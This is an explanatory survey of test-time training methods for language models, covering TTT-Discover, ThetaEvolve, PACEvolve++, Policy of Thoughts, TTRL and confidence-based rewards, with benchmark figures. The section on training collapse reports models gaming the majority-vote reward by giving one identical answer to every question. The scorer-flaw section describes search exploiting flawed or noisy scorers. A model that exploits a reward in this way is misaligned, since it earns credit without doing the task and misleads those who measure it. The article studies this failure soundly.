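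The margins vary widely. On the A100 processor, the new TriMul kernel takes less than half as long as the best human one, even though training used timings from the H100 only. The lead in AtCoder contest 39 is 65 points out of 567,000, and that run started from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth.

On Erdős's problem, plain sampling, with neither training nor a buffer, had already achieved about three-eighths of the improvement over AlphaEvolve's bound. The result also depends on the base model. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover reached only 0.380932, slightly worse than the best human bound.

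The model's programs are mostly skilful combinations of known techniques. For Erdős's problem, the final program combines gradient descent with random changes and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. It found an asymmetric function with 600 steps, whereas AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95 steps.

On the first autocorrelation problem, the model switched from gradient methods to linear programming, following ideas in earlier human work. It then concentrated the computation on the positions where the convolution was close to its peak. The best TriMul kernel merges many small operations to reduce memory traffic and uses NVIDIA's library for the large matrix multiplication.

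TTT-Discover failed to set a record in two of these cases. Its bound on the second autocorrelation problem fell short of AlphaEvolve's. On the MLA task, it came close to the best human kernel but did not beat it by a statistically significant margin on any of three test machines. The training runs timed MLA kernels on H200 processors because MI300X processors were not available at scale. The best of these kernels relied mostly on one configuration of PyTorch's automatic compiler, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues say may limit further improvement.

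### What the training contributes

Independent sampling uses neither the buffer nor weight updates, so the comparison with 25,600 samples doesn't show how much each contributes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two effects for the TriMul kernel on the H100, using the same number of samples each time. Their times come from their own evaluator, so they differ slightly from the official ones above.

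| Training | Starting points | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | Usually the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Entropic, $\beta=2$ | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | No reuse | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No reuse | 5,329 |
| None | No reuse | 5,352 |

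Reusing solutions reduces the time more than training does. Reuse alone cuts it from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds, while training alone barely helps. With reuse, training for the average reward saves only another 75 microseconds, whereas training with the entropic objective saves 858, which brings the time below the best human result of 1,371.

This supports the argument that the objective should match the goal, but the evidence is one run per row on one problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. The runs also use the same number of samples, which leaves out the compute used for the weight updates. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) examines whether an evolving memory can replace those updates.

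On the denoising task, search with a fixed model did nearly as well as TTT-Discover. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, and scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two test datasets, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for TTT-Discover. OpenEvolve did clearly worse on the mathematical problems, but its prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off at the length limit, so those comparisons understate what search with a fixed model can do.

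### Whether the records still stand

The mathematical records lasted only a few months. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents publish solutions to open problems and build on each other's work. By May 2026, its agents had lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380871, and a separate system, SimpleTES, had then lowered it to 0.380868. EinsteinArena's agents also improved the first autocorrelation bound from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609 and the second from 0.9610 to 0.9626.

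These agents had an advantage because they could download the previous best solutions. On the second autocorrelation problem, they started from the 50,000-step functions that AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover had found. One agent got a better score by doubling the number of steps, and the best result used 400,000. The new records show that other methods could improve on TTT-Discover's solutions, but not that the agents could have matched TTT-Discover from scratch.

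Some earlier improvements to the Erdős bound were much larger than these. *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, an online table of published bounds, lists upper bounds of 0.5 from 1955, 0.382002 from 1996 and 0.380927 from 2016. The 2016 improvement was about 22 times as large as the one TTT-Discover made over AlphaEvolve. The best lower bound in the table is 0.379005, so the true constant could still be well below every upper bound found so far.

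### ThetaEvolve

Before TTT-Discover, *ThetaEvolve* described an open-source system that also trains on its own search for better bounds. The system simplifies AlphaEvolve and adds reinforcement learning. It uses one language model where AlphaEvolve uses several, keeps a large database of programs, and samples many changes in each batch. It penalises outputs that only repeat what is already in the database. Its training objective resembles GRPO, so it still rewards attempts for beating the group average.

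ThetaEvolve used an 8-billion-parameter model, a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B. It started from AlphaEvolve's solution to the first autocorrelation problem and improved the bound from 1.50317 to 1.50314, though its function looks very similar to AlphaEvolve's. Starting from scratch, ThetaEvolve reached 1.50681, while TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 with fewer rollouts and the original Qwen3-8B, reportedly the weaker model. On the second autocorrelation problem, the two systems scored almost the same, 0.9468 for ThetaEvolve and 0.9472 for TTT-Discover. Both matched AlphaEvolve's best result for packing 26 circles into a square to six decimal places.

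Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the advantage to their objective and their rule for choosing starting points. This explanation is plausible for the first autocorrelation problem, but the systems differ in several other ways, including the base model.

In *ThetaEvolve*, training consistently beat search with the same model held fixed, across two models and four problems. The trained models also improved faster on problems they had not trained on, which TTT-Discover did not test. The updates apparently taught the models something general about improving programs, beyond the details of the training problem.

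### When each score is expensive

A batch of 512 attempts is practical when scoring takes seconds or a few minutes, but not when scoring each attempt requires training a neural network. *PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addressed problems that require such training, allowing up to 20 minutes to score each candidate and drawing only eight samples per prompt.

A small model, called the advisor, proposes ideas, judges whether they are new and chooses one to try. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the code. Only the advisor is trained. When a small model also had to write the code, it often failed, so the reward depended more on whether the program ran than on whether the idea was good.

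Small groups also call for a different objective. With eight samples, one outlier can dominate the entropic objective. GRPO has the opposite weakness late in a run, when all the candidates score about the same. It divides by the standard deviation, which turns small differences, possibly just noise, into large updates. PACEvolve++ changes its objective as the run proceeds:

$$A_i = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde A_i^{\text{group}} + \alpha\,\tilde A_i^{\text{best-of-}k}.$$

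The first term measures how far candidate $i$ is above or below the group mean. The second measures how much the best score in a subset of $k$ candidates would fall without $i$, across every subset that includes $i$. With eight candidates and $k=4$, the worst three can never have the best score in a subset, so the second term is zero for them. Both terms are rescaled to comparable size, and $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the model learns from all the candidates early on, and training later rewards those that could set a new best score.

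Yan and colleagues compared objectives within the same search system on three problems: spreading a language model's workload across processors, recommending videos, and predicting the effects of combined protein mutations. The combined scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter advisor and are derived from the separate measures they report. Higher scores are better.

| Objective | Workload | Recommendation | Proteins |
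|---|---|---|---|
| PACEvolve++ | 0.273 | 0.127 | 0.649 |
| GRPO-style, as in ThetaEvolve | 0.267 | 0.122 | 0.618 |
| Best-of-$k$ throughout | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.622 |
| Entropic, as in TTT-Discover | 0.247 | 0.118 | 0.617 |

The entropic objective ranks last in every column, and Yan and colleagues found it the least stable in training. These results are compatible with its success on kernels, where each group had 64 attempts and the model was much larger. Together, the findings suggest that the objective depends on large groups.

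The evidence for the new objective is limited because scoring took so many resources that Yan and colleagues could not repeat any run. On the workload problem, their earlier system without training reached about the same final score, though it needed twice as many iterations. On the other two problems, training led to better solutions.

### Problems that a program can test

TTT-Discover works only with graded rewards, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the most important next step is to handle pass-or-fail problems. One workaround is to train on easier variants of the problem, as DeepMind's AlphaProof does for mathematical proofs. For programming problems, a simpler option is to give partial credit using a suite of unit tests.

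*Policy of Thoughts* (Jiao, Xian and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of tests a program passes as the reward. The system searches a tree of programs for up to 20 rounds, with three candidates in each. If a candidate passes every test, the search stops and returns it. Otherwise, the system uses GRPO to update a small adapter and continues the search with the changed model. It discards the adapter after each problem. A separate set of hidden tests grades the final program.

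Partial credit can provide a training signal even when every program fails. If three programs pass two, five and five of ten tests, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. Under pass-or-fail scoring, all three would get zero. With partial credit, only 13% to 17% of groups had identical rewards. But partial credit can also reward a program that passes half the tests with an approach that can never pass them all, such as an algorithm that is too slow for large inputs.

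On version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 27.4% of the problems with a single attempt, 37.1% with the tree search alone and 49.7% with search and updates. Eight runs with different random seeds gave almost the same final score.

Search with updates beat search alone by 12.6 points, but search alone was a weak baseline. It did no better than drawing twenty independent samples from the fixed model, which reached 37.7%. RethinkMCTS, a fixed-model search that revises faulty reasoning, reached 44.1%, only 5.6 points below search with updates. On LiveCodeBench version 5, Policy of Thoughts solved 57.5% of the problems using about 3.9 petaflops of computation per problem, including training, while RethinkMCTS solved 49.8% using 6.1. Policy of Thoughts may use less computation partly because its search stops as soon as a program passes.

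Keeping the adapter from one problem to the next lowered the score on version 6 to 44.3%. Learning from one programming problem seems to have interfered with solving the next, whereas *ThetaEvolve* reports transfer between problems.

For problems without tests, Jiao and colleagues used a language model as the scorer. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 20.9% without the method, 28.4% when it judged its own attempts and 32.3% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model judged them. Model judges are not exact, and the baselines had no comparable search, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the updates themselves.

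### When the scorer has a flaw

Code that implements an exact formula can still have bugs, and a search for extreme scores is likely to find them. Bianchi and colleagues repeatedly had to strengthen EinsteinArena's scorers against invalid solutions, numerical instability and overflow.

Their clearest example is the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Agents working in 11 dimensions reduced the total overlap of a 594-sphere arrangement from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-50}$. Any overlap makes an arrangement invalid, but ordinary computer arithmetic can't reliably measure one this small, so Bianchi and colleagues switched the scorer to 80-digit arithmetic. An agent then found that the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers and rounded them, which removed the overlap and made the solution provably valid.

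Unlike those agents, TTT-Discover updates its weights. A false record enters its buffer with the highest rank, so the system is likely to choose it as a starting point. The entropic objective then makes the record's successors count most heavily in the update. A final check would reject the false solution, but by then the run might have used most of its budget improving it.

Noisy scores cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 1,000 kernels all take 2,000 microseconds, and timings have a random error of 1%. The fastest measurement will typically be around 1,935 microseconds, an apparent gain of 3% due to luck alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore selected at least 20 kernels for each task, timed each one three more times on the target processor and submitted the one with the lowest average time.

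They also built checks into the reward. A step function scores zero if it breaks the rules of the problem, for example by taking a value outside the allowed range. A kernel scores zero unless its output matches a reference program's within a set tolerance, which they checked using the competition's own code. For the AtCoder problems, they trained on locally generated tests and submitted the result to the official hidden tests. For denoising, they trained on pancreas data and reported scores on two other datasets.

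Outside experts then reviewed the solutions. Davide Torlo, a mathematician, said that the two new bounds are easy to confirm, since anyone can evaluate the published functions and check the constraints. The kernel competition's organisers accepted the TriMul kernels as correct but noted that they store intermediate values at low precision. The competition allows this, but it might cause numerical problems in a full application.

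Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT, raised the broader concern that the new denoising algorithm's better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give a similar warning, and some steps in their algorithm optimise the benchmark's metric directly. Unlike a better bound on Erdős's constant, which is the result mathematicians wanted, a better denoising score is only a proxy for the result biologists want.

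## Training towards the model's most common answer

A mathematics competition has no unit tests and gives no score for nearly right answers, but a system can still reward a model when its answer matches the majority vote among its own attempts. *TTRL*, by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, introduced this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, in April 2025 and was presented at NeurIPS that year.

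### The algorithm

For each question in a benchmark, the model writes 64 responses. A short program extracts the final answer from each one and takes the most frequent answer as the majority-vote label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The system then updates the model with GRPO, using 32 of the 64 responses. The other 32 only make the vote steadier, which takes less compute than also training on them.

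The system draws new responses and takes a new vote each time it returns to a question, which it does many times. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through the 500 questions of MATH-500 and 80 passes through the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. They adapted the model to each benchmark separately.

Suppose the system uses the same eight responses to the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" for both the vote and training. The answers are 24, 24, 24, 18, 18, 12, 22 and 30, so the label is 24. Three responses earn a reward of 1 and five earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48.

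| Answer | Responses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 12, 22, 30 | 1 each | 0 | −0.77 |

The update makes the three responses that end in 24 more probable and the other five less probable. Here the label happens to be right, since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors. If three responses had ended in 18 and two in 24, the same method would have trained the model towards 18.

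### Results

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after adaptation. AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
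| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains are large in mathematics but small on GPQA. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 29.1% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, so its votes can't have held much information. Models that almost never solve a question also gain little, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

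The method also improved models already trained extensively in reasoning. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B rose from 72.5% to 82.5% on AIME, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B rose from 66.7% to 75.0%. These scores come from four responses to each of the 30 questions, so Qwen3-8B went from 87 to 99 correct responses out of 120.

The *TTRL* conference poster reports a different AIME result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a rise from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from five to thirteen correct answers out of 30. The main table averages 16 responses per question, sampled with some randomness. The poster uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so gives one answer per question. The 16.7% also comes from another group's evaluation.

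Whether the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shows any gain on AIME depends on the decoding method. Training raised its sampled accuracy from 7.7% to 15.8%, but its greedy accuracy stayed at 20.0%. Sampled accuracy can change without greedy accuracy changing because training can make a model give its most common answer more often without changing which answer that is.

Part of the improvement on MATH-500 has little to do with mathematics. Before adaptation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was probably capable of solving many of the easiest problems, but it rambled or failed to state its answer in the expected form. It answered only 25.9% of them correctly, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty problems, and its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems alone, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. On the hardest problems,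 accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

### How the model can outperform the vote that trained it

At first sight, the original model's majority vote should be the most that TTRL can achieve. He and colleagues make this precise. If the majority answer has probability $p$, and the system optimises fully against the current label, the new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

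where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a probability of 37.5% moves to 62%, and a second round takes it to 82%. Real updates go only part of the way each time. He and colleagues prove that if the winning answer to a question never changes, the model ends up giving that answer every time. If this held for every question, the trained model's accuracy would equal the accuracy of the first vote.

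Zuo and colleagues found that training raised the model's accuracy above that of the original model's majority vote. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than that of the original model's vote over 16 responses. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single response after training was more accurate on average than the original model's vote over 64 responses on every benchmark they tested.

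So the winning answer must have changed on some questions, which is possible because the system keeps recomputing the labels. Suppose that 12 of the original model's 64 responses to the divisor question give 18 and 10 give the correct answer, 24, so the first label is wrong. From training on other questions where the vote is right, the model learns to add one to each exponent before multiplying. If 24 then receives 15 votes and 18 receives 11, the label changes to 24, and later updates reinforce the correct answer. Older self-training methods label the questions only once, at the start, so they cannot correct labels this way. In the AMC run, the accuracy of single responses and of the vote rose together.

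Zuo and colleagues offer a second explanation, which they call the "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 24 and the model's eight answers are 18, 18, 24, 12, 22, 30, 36 and 48. The label is 18, the most common answer, so the first three answers get the wrong reward. The other five get a reward of 0, as they would have with the true label. The more the wrong answers differ from one another, the more of them get the right reward. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, its most common answer made up 16.6% of responses on average. Only 37% of its labels were correct, but 92% of its rewards were.

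The 92% figure is weak evidence that the rewards are useful, because the model was right only about 13% of the time. A rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. In the example, the two responses that answer 18 get an advantage of +1.73, while the correct one gets −0.58, the same as the other wrong answers. Most rewards are correct because the wrong answers are scattered, but on a mislabelled question all the positive reinforcement still goes to a wrong answer. The gain more likely comes from the correctly labelled questions, including what the model learns from them that helps with the rest. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

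### How much the true labels would add

To measure how much accuracy is lost without known answers, Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true labels. Because this run trains on the test answers, its accuracy should be an upper limit for the method. The accuracy curves with and without the true labels stayed close together.

The gap between training on vote labels and training on true labels depends on the model. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) ran the same comparison three times on each of two models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 83.8% with vote labels and 85.1% with true labels. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 77.0% with vote labels and 87.9% with true labels. They attribute the general model's larger gap to its noisier votes. Some of that 10.9-point gap may also come from memorisation, since a model trained repeatedly on 500 questions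 with their answers can learn the answers themselves.

Testing on questions the model wasn't trained on avoids that problem. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and tested it on MATH500. Its score rose from 54.4% before training to 63.6%, whether the training labels were the correct answers or the model's own most common answers.

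### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, but confidence rewards need only the model's token probabilities. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and let $V$ be the vocabulary. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use negative entropy, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the response:

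$$R_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

It is highest, at zero, when the model is certain of every token. Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary:

$$R_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big).$$

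The entropy reward and self-certainty can rank responses differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model might give one token 97% probability and the others 1% each, or give two tokens 49.9% each and the others 0.1% each. The first distribution has lower entropy (0.17 against 0.71), so it gets the higher entropy reward. The second has higher self-certainty (2.42 against 2.08), because self-certainty depends heavily on how close to zero the unlikely tokens' probabilities are, even if the likely tokens are tied.

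Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME 2024 questions with several rewards, none of which uses the answers.

| Reward | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| No training | 11.0% |
| Correct answer format only | 15.6% |
| Random | 15.6% |
| Majority vote | 17.2% |
| Self-certainty | 20.0% |
| Low entropy | 27.0% |

A random reward produces nearly five points of the gain, so that part requires no information about correctness. The entropy reward's lead is specific to AIME. On the other four benchmarks, low entropy, self-certainty and voting scored within about four points of each other, and each came first on at least one.

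Zhao and colleagues tested self-certainty on new questions. After training with self-certainty on the separate MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% it reached when trained with votes or true labels. But its score on LiveCodeBench rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on mathematics with true labels resulted in 8.5%.

A vote requires several responses, scores each one as zero or one, and uses only the final answers. Confidence rewards score each response separately, based on all its tokens, including the reasoning. They also apply to essays and programs, where two good responses rarely match. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems. It reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps with the entropy reward, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps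 with real unit tests. Its score then declined with further entropy training.

### Training only 100,000 numbers

A 7-billion-parameter model may not need to change much to gain from its own votes. Vakada and colleagues froze all the original weights and trained a single bias vector $b_l$ in each layer $l$:

$$\text{FFN}_l(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,h) + b_l.$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, and the two matrices belong to the original model. The vector $b_l$ has 3,584 entries, so 28 layers have 100,352 trainable numbers. It shifts the layer's output by the same amount for every input, whereas the change LoRA makes depends on the input. Otherwise the method is the same as TTRL, except that the rewards are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which doesn't change the GRPO advantages.

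The table compares it with a vote among the unadapted model's answers and with training all the weights. The last four rows are benchmarks of diagrams, visual logic puzzles, mathematics with images, and audio.

| Model and benchmark | Unadapted | Vote, no training | Biases only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 56.0 | 65.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 45.9 | 73.4 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
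| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AI2D | 73.6 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LogicVista | 37.5 | 40.9 | 43.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVista | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAU | 57.4 | 60.5 | 60.9 | 61.9 |

On MATH-500, the biases give most of the benefit of full training with about one-sixteenth of the GPU time. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, voting without training already gives 27.5 of the 30.8 points. Training mainly adds convenience there, since the adapted model needs one response per question instead of dozens.

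The bias-only method did slightly worse with true labels than with majority-vote labels. With true labels, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.3%. A constant shift in each layer may be too limited a change for the model to benefit from more accurate labels.

The location of the trainable numbers matters as well as how many there are. A LoRA adapter with exactly 100,352 parameters brought Qwen2.5-7B to 69.3% on MATH-500, and on LogicVista it left the model below its unadapted score. Vakada and colleagues explain this with a bound on the improvement from one small step:

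$$J(w^+) - J(w) \geq \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert P_S\, g\rVert^2.$$

$J$ is the training objective, $g$ is its full gradient, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_S$ keeps only the part of the gradient that the trainable parameters can follow. Training the bias of one layer at a time, across nine layers, gave higher accuracy for layers where this part of the gradient was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

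### Images and audio

MM-UPT, which *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) lists among the successors to TTRL, applied voting to questions about images. The algorithm needs no change, because the model's response still ends with an answer that a program can count.

Vakada and colleagues checked where their gains came from. On the diagram questions, part of the improvement came from the model giving answers in a form that the grading program could read. On MMAU, phoneme-counting questions make up 15.3% of the benchmark but account for about two-thirds of the gain. Accuracy on the other 847 questions rose by 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. On MathVista, the adapted model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people in a picture, which happened to give it one more correct answer overall.

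Images add another source of shared mistakes, because a model that misreads a chart may misread it the same way in every response. *TIMBRE* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects answers under four conditions, combining the original image or one with altered colours and added noise with the original question or the model's own rewording of it. It chooses the label using a weighted harmonic mean of each answer's share of the votes, which penalises answers that do badly under any condition. A transformation gets less weight if it changes the model's confidence a lot. Suppose answer A gets 60%, 60%, 10% and 10% of the votes, and answer B gets 30% each time. A has the higher ordinary average, 35% to 30%, but with equal weights its harmonic mean is only 17%, so B becomes the label.

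TIMBRE scored higher than TTRV, an earlier vision-language method that rewards frequent answers, in 16 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Both methods used 64 responses per question.

### Gains on questions outside the adaptation set

Zuo and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to one benchmark at a time and found that it also improved on the others. Vakada and colleagues applied the biases trained on MATH-500, without further training, to 4,500 other MATH problems. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 46.3% to 70.9% on these problems, a gain of 24.6 points, compared with 30.8 on the questions it had trained on. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 22.9 points on the new problems and 23.5 on the old ones. Training on the target questions rather than similar ones therefore added about six points for Qwen2.5-7B and less than one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

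The results with images are less consistent. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the adapted models improved on the questions used for adaptation in all 18 combinations, by an average of 4.0 points. On held-out questions from the same benchmarks, they improved in 13 combinations and got worse in five, with an average gain of 2.4 points. All three model sizes lost accuracy on held-out questions from MathVision, a collection of competition problems with figures. The held-out MathVision scores reported for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models are identical under every method, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

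Accuracy on new questions can rise even when the training labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect and trained the model on them with TTRL's reward. After 100 steps, none of the labels matched the true answers, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. They argue that training makes the model favour its preferred answers more strongly on other questions too, which helps wherever those answers are right.

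## When the most common answer is wrong

A vote among a model's responses can pick a wrong answer for two reasons. The wrong answer may be the model's most probable answer, so it would win the vote in any large sample. Or the right answer may be the most probable, but another answer happens to appear more often in this sample. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates the two errors for questions with two possible answers.

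Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single response is correct, and let the system draw $m$ responses, an odd number. $B$ is 1 if the model favours the wrong answer ($\rho < 1/2$) and 0 if it favours the right one. $V$ is the probability that the winner of the vote differs from the answer the model favours. The probability $U$ that the vote is wrong is then

$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

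If the model's most probable answer is right, $U$ equals $V$ and shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. If that answer is wrong, $U$ equals $1-V$ and approaches 1.

With 65 responses and 60% accuracy per response, the vote is wrong about 5% of the time. The bound is loose and guarantees only that this error rate is at most 27%. At 40% accuracy, the vote is wrong about 95% of the time. With 257 responses, the error rate falls to 0.05% at 60% accuracy and rises to 99.95% at 40%. At 40% accuracy, the vote is right only when the sample is unrepresentative, which becomes less likely as more responses are drawn.

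With more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common with far less than half of the responses. The formula is then no longer exact, because when the model's most likely answer is wrong, a sample that differs from it may be wrong too. But drawing more samples still can't correct a model whose most likely answer is wrong.

### What goes wrong during training

*TTRL* attributes its failures to unsuitable training settings and to models that know too little about the task, but longer runs exposed a problem with the reward itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used vote rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, with 32 responses per problem. Accuracy on three other competition sets initially rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what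 training with true labels finally achieved, and then fell sharply.

By step 1,200 the model was writing incoherent text and giving 1 as its answer to every question. The reward had jumped just as accuracy dropped. If a model always gives the same answer, its answer always matches the most common one, so it earns the maximum reward on every question without solving any. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same outcome for Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. In one response, the model correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0.

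He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five label-free rewards, tuning the settings for each reward separately. Better settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. It declined most slowly with the voting and self-certainty rewards, and the most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 steps.

Collapse was more likely with more problems. In 600 steps of equal size, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but the model exploited the reward in every run with 512 or more. A run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also stayed stable. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon settles on one answer to each problem, so all the advantages become zero and training stops. With a large set, they suggest, unfamiliar problems keep providing gradients that reward consistency, and the easiest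 way to be consistent everywhere is to give the same answer to every problem.

Test-time training can collapse even on a small benchmark, though it should be safer than training on a large collection because most benchmarks are small. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports accuracy at the end of each run instead of at its best point. Training with TTRL collapsed on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 for two of five models, both of which had started below 1% accuracy. It did not collapse for any of the five during 40 passes through the 500 questions of MATH500. A model's initial accuracy seems to matter at least as much as the number of questions.

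The answer format also affects whether TTRL works. On 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, TTRL lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) found that on medical multiple-choice questions, TTRL made the model more consistent but left the accuracy of its majority vote almost unchanged. Because medical questions might just be harder, the paper also includes a controlled test on AMC problems. Performance under TTRL improved steadily when the model had to write its own answer, but collapsed when the same problems came with a short list of options. Different mistakes in a free-form problem usually lead to different numbers, which splits the wrong votes, whereas with four options they often lead to the same letter.

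Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 70% of its responses and another in 30%. If training moves these to 100% and 0%, the average is still 50%, but the model no longer solves the second problem. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted the MATH-500 problems by how each model's performance on them changed during TTRL. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems and newly learned 0.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse on 13.8% and newly learned 0.6%. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% and newly learned 0.4%, but it already solved 74.4% of the problems reliably, so fewer were at risk of degrading.

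### Why many wrong labels do little harm

Despite these failures, training often helps even when a large share of the labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to training in batches. Each update adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the sum to weights that all of them share. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the gradients from the other questions accounted for the rest.

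In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's most common answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update would still raise the chance of a correct response on 82% of them.

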